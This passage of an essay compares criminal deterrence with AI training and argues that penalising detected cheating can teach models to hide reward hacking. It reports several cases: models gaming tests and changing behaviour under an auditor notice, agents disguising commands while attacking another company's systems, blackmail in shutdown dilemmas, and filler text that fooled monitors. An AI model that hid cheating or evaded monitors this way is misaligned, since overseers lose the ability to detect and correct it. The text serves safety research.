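| Cost of hiding | The offender's own time and money | Often nothing, unless hiding lowers the reward |
| Alternative | Not offending | An honest answer, which may fail |
| What changes | The offender's decisions | The model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers |

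The penalty in both cases depends on detection, so a fall in arrests or flagged answers can mean either less misconduct or better hiding.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, calculates when a model gains by hiding its cheating. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 40% of hidden cheating, and a caught answer loses its whole reward. Hidden cheating is then better for the model than open cheating if the burden of hiding is less than half the reward. If developers add a penalty as large as the reward, that threshold rises to the full reward. Harsher penalties likewise make precautions more valuable to offenders, because precautions reduce the chance of being punished.

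Hochberg also reanalysed 266 training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which researchers penalised coding models using deception probes. In 119 runs, the final model had a low average probe score. In 75 of these, the share of programs that passed the visible test was more than 10 percentage points higher than the share that passed every test. A low score was therefore a poor sign that a model's programs worked, though the gap doesn't prove deliberate cheating.

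The penalties may still have helped. Gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty and in 13 of 90 runs with the largest penalty. This resembles the economic model of crime, in which a higher penalty reduces offending, although the number of detected offenders is a misleading measure of the reduction.

### Who has made the comparison before?

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies criminological theories to recent incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. It compares restrictive deterrence with the finding that penalising a model's reasoning can hide its intentions without stopping the misbehaviour. The paper calls the comparison an analogy because nobody has shown that offenders and models change their behaviour for the same reason.

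Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *'Hard AI Crime'* that Becker's economic theory may suit some AI agents better than it suits people, who often misjudge risks and have moral rights that limit how the state may punish them. Developers can design an agent to choose whatever action has the highest expected value, so a large enough sanction should change its choice.

In one example, an AI trader can earn 2 units by trading honestly or 10 by manipulating the market. Manipulation has a 20% chance of detection, and a detected trader would lose 2 units through damage to its reputation, so manipulation earns 9.6 units on average. Adding a 100-unit sanction for detected manipulation would reduce that average to −10.4, and the trader would stay honest.

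However, Nerantzi and Sartor assume that the trader cannot affect its chance of detection. If it could lower that chance to 2% by spending 1 unit on disguising its trades, manipulation would be worth about 7 units on average, even with the sanction, and the trader would go back to it. Their proposal needs the same correction that Malik made to Becker's.

Current language models also don't behave much like this trader, which has fixed preferences. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, asked seven models to choose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. A sentence telling a model that it was under pressure raised its measured impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold when the sentence followed an earlier set of answers. Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledge that the kind of agent they describe is still rare.

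The economic theory fits the training process better than it fits the model, because training pushes towards higher total reward whether or not the resulting model weighs benefits against penalties when it answers.

### Hiding without fear

Suppose that when a penalty begins, open cheating is 90 times as common as hidden cheating in a model's answers, and each training step raises the ratio of hidden to open by 10%. Hidden cheating becomes more common than open cheating after about 47 steps. If open cheating starts out 9,000 times as common, this takes about 96 steps. A developer who looked for hidden cheating early might find almost none and wrongly conclude that the penalty was safe.

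This process doesn't require the model to have any information about the monitor. Zhou and Tao never gave their model the monitor's score or told it which monitor they were using. Yet in one run, all 128 final answers began with the same sort of filler about carefully reading the tests. Of the 120 cheating answers, 119 just returned the result that the visible test expected. The monitor checked for signs that the model's answer was fixed early, and the filler delayed those signs.

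Hochberg compares this process to natural selection. The immune system destroys the tumour cells it recognises and can leave the rest. But he points out that mutations are blind, whereas training changes a model in the direction that raises its expected reward. A penalty can therefore create new ways of hiding as well as favour existing ones.

Selection also affects offenders. Suppose 50 careful thieves and 50 careless ones work in a city, and each year the police permanently remove 10% of the careful thieves and half of the careless ones. After three years, about 36 careful thieves and six careless ones remain. The remaining thieves are more careful on average, although none of them has changed his methods. Researchers who interview active offenders may therefore overestimate how much those offenders learned from the threat of arrest.

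Offenders also change their methods on purpose, and Gibbs's definition covers only changes a person makes at least partly to lower a risk he perceives. Concealment that appears in a model through training alone doesn't meet that condition. This is the best argument against calling it restrictive deterrence, however similar the results look.

Punishment that doesn't affect a model's training can also fail to influence the model. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which AI agents could be sanctioned for crimes. In one study, an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on. Anchor had instructions to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a setback. Repeated sanctions might have made a person fear the next one, but they didn't change Anchor's instructions.

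### Models that respond to being watched

Some models behave differently when told they are being watched. Ozer and Nti gave models 20 coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no correct program could pass every test. They told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the tests. In half the attempts, they added that a human auditor would review every change to the files.

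| Model | Cheated without the auditor notice | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Training cannot explain the differences between the two columns, because each model's parameters stayed the same. Kimi and GPT-5.6 responded to the notice itself. But in their main analysis, which they had planned in advance, Ozer and Nti combined five of the models and found an effect that could be due to chance. They analysed individual models afterwards and added Kimi and Gemini late, so the results for individual models need repeating.

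It is also unclear whether the notice worked as a threat. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) sets out several theories of why agents comply. If deterrence is the reason, compliance should depend on how likely and how large the penalty is. If rules work by showing what behaviour is appropriate, the wording should matter as well.

One of Ozer and Nti's results favours the second explanation. When they told the models to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, and to report the conflict, the models no longer cheated in any of the 280 attempts, even though the instruction contained no threat. The auditor notice may have worked partly in the same way, by suggesting that the rule against editing tests was serious. In another experiment, reported in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents treated an auditor as someone to report to rather than someone to fear.

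A model's reasoning can help to show whether it is responding to a threat, but it is easy to misread, because a model can think about detection without planning to avoid it. In 35% of the cheating attempts, the model considered in its reasoning whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. Kimi did so most often, in 72% of its cheating attempts, yet it told the user at least part of what it had done every time.

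An incident in July 2026 gives clearer evidence of deliberate hiding. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Some wrongly believed that the test's scorer would audit the record of their actions. According to Hochberg, they disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the records that investigators examined. They discussed this openly in their reasoning. The incident shows that agents can try to hide their actions when they expect a check, but it doesn't show that they learned to do so from being trained against a monitor.

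Researchers need to train copies of the same model with and without a penalty, then measure cheating with a held-out check, to show that the penalty produced concealment. To show that a model responds to being watched, they need to keep its parameters fixed and change only what it can observe about the monitoring. Even then, selection may have produced the response. Hochberg describes an experiment in which a researcher eliminated computer programs that copied themselves faster than their parents had. The programs evolved to detect the test and stop copying during it, without understanding what a test was.

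### What it costs to hide, and what it costs to quit

Offenders pay for their own precautions, and in the economic model that expense helps deter them. A trained model has no money to spend, and Lemieux and Abouzeid note that developers and victims bear the costs of its misconduct. Training discourages hiding only if hiding lowers the total reward, and a few sentences of filler may lower it very little.

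KL regularisation can lower a trained model's payoff when it hides its cheating. But when hiding barely lowers the payoff, the effect of a penalty for detected cheating depends almost entirely on detection. In Hochberg's model, if cheating lowers the payoff by 2% of the reward and hiding it lowers the payoff by another 2%, the monitor must catch more than 96% of hidden cheating to eliminate it on tasks that the trained model cannot solve honestly.

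Such tasks have no close equivalent in Ned's life. He can take a job and stop going to the station, but a model in training has to answer every problem, and developers may give it thousands more with the same flaw. It can "quit" only by answering honestly, which earns no reward if the task is impossible.

A model can benefit from hiding its cheating even when it isn't sure that a task is impossible. In one of Hochberg's examples, hidden cheating has a higher expected reward than honest work once the chance that the task is unsolvable exceeds 8%. This is a theoretical result, and nobody has measured the threshold in a real model. Similarly, an offender with poor job prospects has less reason to give up crime.

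### The same result for a different reason

Criminologists have found that the certainty of punishment usually deters more than its severity. Wang, Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), where they trained a small model to write answers that an imperfect scoring model would rate highly. They audited some of the answers with better scoring models and penalized those whose original scores were much too high.

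In one experiment, the expected fine stayed the same while the frequency of audits changed. In Becker's simplest theory, both schemes should deter equally. After training with severe fines and audits of 2% of answers, judges preferred the model's answers to those it gave before training 67.2% of the time, compared with 66.6% when there were no audits. With fines a tenth as large and audits of 20% of answers, the figure rose to 71.4%.

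Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the mathematics of training. A rare, very large fine makes a few answers dominate each adjustment to the model, so it learns less from the rest. Frequent audits also supply more accurate scores, though audits of 5% of answers without any fine raised the figure to only 68.0%. Neither explanation involves a model's perceived chance of getting caught, which criminologists usually use to explain how the certainty of punishment affects people.

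A policy that works on offenders may also work in training, but developers should test it there first. Police can sometimes deter people just by making arrest seem more likely, as a visible patrol does. In training, changing how likely detection seems would have no effect on a model that knows nothing about the monitor.

### Running the test again

Developers have a large advantage over the police because they can copy a model and test it repeatedly under different conditions. Nobody can send Ned back to the same evening at the station to see what he would have done without the patrol. Ozer and Nti could run each model on every task with and without the auditor notice, and their first 600 attempts cost $14.23.

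Developers can replay a real incident with a different model. During security tests in 2026, some of Anthropic's Claude models attacked real companies' systems because a mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that when Anthropic recreated the conditions, Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs and newer models in about 30%. For one older model, adding signs that the attack was unauthorised significantly reduced how often the model went ahead.

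Repeated runs also show how much the results depend on chance. If Zhou and Tao had stopped after one successful run, they would have misjudged their monitors. Criminologists usually see only one version of events, but most can study crime without offenders' permission. AI companies, by contrast, hold nearly all the relevant data about their own models and decide how much of it to release.

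## What reduces misconduct without rewarding concealment?

Harsher penalties reduce some misconduct, but they give people more reason to hide the rest. Other remedies make hiding harder or riskier, reduce what people gain from misconduct, or teach better conduct. Each has a drawback, and the evidence for several is thin.

### Charging for the disguise

Lawmakers can punish offenders for concealing their crimes, or they can make concealment harder. Tabbach and Nussim compare these policies and conclude that punishing concealment may backfire. Because only those who get caught face the extra penalty, it gives offenders another reason to avoid getting caught. A tax on the tools of concealment doesn't have this effect, because an offender pays it whether or not the police catch him.

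In the earlier worked example, an offender who faces a £100 penalty spends £16.10 on precautions, which lower his chance of detection from 50% to 10%. The table shows what happens if the law adds £100 to the penalty for anyone caught after taking precautions, if a tax doubles the price of precautions, or if the offence becomes worth £10 less to everyone.

| Change | Precautions per offender, at the original price | Chance of detection | Share of people who offend |
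|---|---|---|---|
| None | £16.10 | 10% | 74% |
| Extra £100 penalty for hiding | £23.00 | 5% | 67% |
| Precautions cost twice as much | £9.20 | 20% | 62% |
| Offence worth £10 less | £16.10 | 10% | 64% |

The sizes of these changes are arbitrary, so the table can't show which policy is best, but the extra penalty increases hiding and the tax reduces it. With the extra penalty, fewer people offend, but the police are half as likely to detect those who do. Tabbach and Nussim conclude that such a penalty can even increase crime. This could happen as it did with Ned, who responded to a higher fine by renting a van and stealing more bicycles.

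They therefore doubt the value of stiffer penalties for obstructing justice. They suggest making third parties, such as lawyers and accountants, liable when they help clients avoid detection. An accountant who risks a fine for disguising a client's income will either refuse or charge more, and the client pays the higher fee in advance.

Many tools of concealment are hard to regulate because they also have honest uses. A tax on high-visibility vests, meant to hinder bicycle thieves, would fall almost entirely on honest builders and road workers. Tabbach and Nussim recommend regulation only where it is feasible, and it seems most feasible for services that honest people rarely need. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't show how much crime such a policy would prevent.

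### Higher penalties for what is harder to find

Tax law usually sets the same penalty for a false claim no matter how well the taxpayer hides it. Raskolnikov's *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* argues that this encourages people to choose the false claims that the government is least likely to detect. It proposes an additional penalty equal to a fraction of the genuine deductions on the same line of the tax return. A false deduction is harder to notice among large genuine ones, so the penalty rises as detection becomes harder.

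Suppose a taxpayer wants to claim $10,000 in false expenses. She can add them to a line with $5,000 of genuine expenses, where the chance of detection is 20%, or to one with $90,000, where it is 4%. If the ordinary penalty is $4,000, the expected penalty is $800 on the first line and $160 on the second. If the penalty also includes 20% of the genuine expenses on the line, it rises to $5,000 on the first line and $22,000 on the second, so the expected penalties become $1,000 and $880. Choosing the larger line now reduces her expected penalty by $120 instead of $640.

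This penalty might have helped in Ecuador, where companies that corrected their revenue often added costs to categories that were hard to check. But a company that invented all the costs on a line would pay nothing extra, because it would have no genuine costs there. Raskolnikov expects the penalty to work less well against outright evasion than against more aggressive forms of tax avoidance.

The proposal may also seem unfair. Two people who make the same false claim could pay very different penalties because one had larger genuine expenses. The larger penalty also gives a taxpayer more reason to forge receipts once she has chosen a line.

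### Reducing the gain from crime

If the station moved its bicycle racks into a locked cage, Ned would have less to gain from going there but no new reason to wear a disguise. In the worked example, making the offence worth £10 less reduces offending from 74% to 64% without changing how much each offender hides. Better-paid honest work has a similar effect in theory.

The main risk is displacement. Steering locks protected new cars in Britain, but thieves turned to older ones. The reviews of policing in high-crime places found that displacement doesn't always happen.

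Focused deterrence combines a threat with a better alternative. The authorities identify the few people or groups responsible for much of a particular problem, warn them directly about the consequences if it continues, and offer services such as help finding work. *Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control* (2018) reviews 24 evaluations of programmes aimed at gang violence, open drug markets and repeat offenders. Overall, the programmes were associated with a moderate reduction in crime.

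None of the 24 evaluations assigned the programme at random, and those with stronger designs found smaller effects, so the average may overstate the benefit. The reviewers call for more research on which activities produce the reductions. A city that introduces warnings and job training together can't easily tell which of them worked.

Whether these programmes reward concealment probably depends on the crime. Shootings are hard to hide, but a fall in open drug dealing may only mean that dealers have moved indoors.

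### Repairing the test

In AI training, the closest equivalent to the locked cage is to fix the flaw that lets cheating earn reward, since a model gains nothing by hiding cheating that earns none. Zhou and Tao's model learned to copy the expected result because a single visible test determined its reward. If the program had also needed to pass the two held-out tests, copying would usually have earned no reward.

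Developers can only fix flaws they know about, and after they fix one, a model may find another, much as the car thieves found older cars. Held-out tests also stop being a separate check on the model once developers move them into the reward, so they need to write new tests.

Some flaws are also too hard to fix by adding another test. Developers often use another model to grade answers that a computer can't check automatically. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues report a few cases from OpenAI's largest training runs in which a model's final response contained text that fooled the monitors and seemed likely to be aimed at the grading model.

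When developers can't remove every flaw from a training test, they can use inoculation prompting. During training, they tell the model that exploiting the flaw is acceptable in this exercise, then leave out that instruction when people use the model. The aim is to keep the model from learning to cheat in general. Inoculation prompting doesn't replace fixing the test, because it doesn't stop the cheating during training and it relies on the model treating the permission as specific to the exercise.

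### Keeping monitors out of training

A developer can also run a monitor without using its score as a reward or penalty. Training then does not directly favour cheating that this monitor misses. If the developer instead added a second monitor to the reward to penalise concealment, training would favour cheating that both monitors miss. This is the AI version of the problem Tabbach and Nussim found with punishing concealment.

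Keeping a monitor out of the reward doesn't protect it completely, because developers may still use it to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains 100 models, of which 10 are honest and 90 cheat, and the monitor misses 20% of the cheating ones. If the developer keeps every model that passes, 10 honest models and 18 cheating ones will remain. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining models cheat, even though the monitor judged 82 of the original 100 correctly. Developers therefore need at least one check that they don't use to choose a model.

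OpenAI says that it does not directly reward or penalise the content or style of a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. According to the company's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the reason is that a model should have a private space where it isn't punished for anything it writes. But Guan and colleagues at OpenAI call this boundary "porous".

Training pressure can reach a model's reasoning in several ways. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that rewards for the final answer may spill over into the reasoning. A limit on length encourages a model to leave things out. Guan and colleagues add that deliberative alignment, one of OpenAI's safety methods, intentionally includes a single training step that selects reasoning for its content. They warn that this could also lead a model to hide its reasoning.

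Developers can try to block the spillover from final answers. One way is to have separate models write the reasoning and the answer, so that learning to write safer answers doesn't directly change the model that reasons. Another is to apply the answer's reward only to the words of the answer during training. The tests in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* were encouraging, but both methods complicate training, and they can't help if developers accidentally grade the reasoning itself.

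### Measuring whether the reasoning stays useful

OpenAI has built 13 evaluations to detect when a model's reasoning becomes less useful to a monitor. In one, the model gets a coding task that it can't complete honestly, so if its program passes the tests, it must have cheated. In another, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the answer.

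Guan and colleagues score most of these evaluations by multiplying the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged. A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and leaves 95% of harmless cases unflagged scores 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike ordinary accuracy, this score doesn't change just because one model misbehaves more often than another, so it allows a fairer comparison.

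The researchers tracked the score during the training of two of OpenAI's leading models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. It rose early and then stayed mostly steady, although it dropped noticeably midway through for Codex Max. They conclude that reinforcement learning had not seriously damaged monitoring at that scale, but stress that they examined only two training runs.

They also trained two smaller models to hide their reasoning, to see whether the evaluations would detect it. They rewarded one for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score fell sharply, mostly because it wrote much less, and some of its reasoning eventually consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel". They penalised the other only for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Its score fell slightly on one of the 13 evaluations, which used impossible coding tasks.

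The second result is partly reassuring, because a narrow penalty did not make the model hide everything. But developers could easily miss the damage, since they would have seen no clear effect without the impossible coding tasks in their evaluations. Guan and colleagues suspect the effect was small because the penalised topics rarely came up during training.

Developers can sometimes get more information from a model's reasoning without changing its reward. Monitors generally do better when a model reasons for longer. A smaller model that reasons for longer can therefore match a larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation and loses a little ability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". Its researchers also asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and let a monitor read the reasoning behind the reply. This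 improved monitoring, but it helped less when the monitor saw only the reply, which suggests that the reasoning revealed more than the reply did.

None of this works if the model can misbehave without writing down its reasoning. In some of OpenAI's tests, a model's tools failed and it could lie just by claiming that it had finished the task. Such a lie takes little planning, and some of the models' reasoning contained no sign of it.

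The problem may be growing as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's encouraging measurements from December 2025 may therefore not apply to current models. More capable models may be harder to monitor because they can do more of the work internally, so these declines don't show that anyone trained the models to hide their reasoning.

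Companies have also broken their own rules against exposing a model's reasoning to grading. Redwood Research described accidents of this kind, and Anthropic's risk report from August 2026 covers such exposure too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in a heading that it happened "Quite a Lot". If so, a company's stated policy is weak evidence that a model's reasoning was free of training pressure, and outsiders need records of which text the reward system had access to.

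### Teaching the reasons

Developers can try to train models to behave well in situations the training didn't cover, instead of trying to catch every kind of misbehaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several ways to do this at Anthropic. The tests used fictional dilemmas in which an AI can pursue its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down.

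Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas very similar to those in the test. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values and why it was acting as it did, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the method is risky because it hides the problem from the test without doing much to fix it. The result resembles concealment, even though nobody penalised the model for failing a monitor. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never used blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the later Claude 4.6 models.

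Training the model to give advice worked better. In these examples, a user rather than the AI faced an ethical problem, and the AI helped the user think it through. This training reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as the larger set of dilemmas did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audits. Because the advice examples were so unlike the test, the improvement is better evidence that the model had learned something general.

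It is less clear that the reasons themselves made the difference. Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice examples to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Advice on ethical problems therefore did little by itself. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, but the rewriting may have improved them in several ways besides giving better reasons.

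Documents can also teach a model what sort of character it should have. In another experiment, training on material about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their principles they were trained on first.

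These methods don't penalise a model for what a monitor finds, so they give it no direct reason to hide misconduct. They could still affect its private reasoning indirectly. Kutasov and colleagues turned off the chain of thought in these examples, so the model learned from explanations addressed to the user. A model that learns to give admirable explanations might also learn to write admirable reasoning, even if its behaviour doesn't improve as much. Researchers need to audit behaviour separately to rule this out.

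Improvements from training on tests sometimes carry over to other situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training to reduce ten known problems, including deception. Each agent tried to improve scores on several safety tests at once without making the model much less capable. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours.

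The difference may arise because it's harder to satisfy several tests with a narrow fix. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three tests for privacy violations, for instance. Chen and colleagues also chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure, so their results are weaker evidence about misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test for.

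Lindsey is more pessimistic about the overall record. He wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and he reports that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who worked mostly with older models and found that some methods carry over and others don't. But it is a reason not to assume that a method that worked on Claude Sonnet 4 will work equally well on a stronger model.

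Outsiders have even less information. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. To judge this, an evaluator would need to know which tests resembled the training data and which the company had kept separate from it.

### How far do outside evaluators trust the monitoring?

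Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, undetected form of misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It is less confident in its safeguards, which it says would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such a problem. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken its case.

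Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

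They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers' main reason for thinking the risk was low will also weaken as models become more capable, unless monitoring or alignment training improves enough to replace it.
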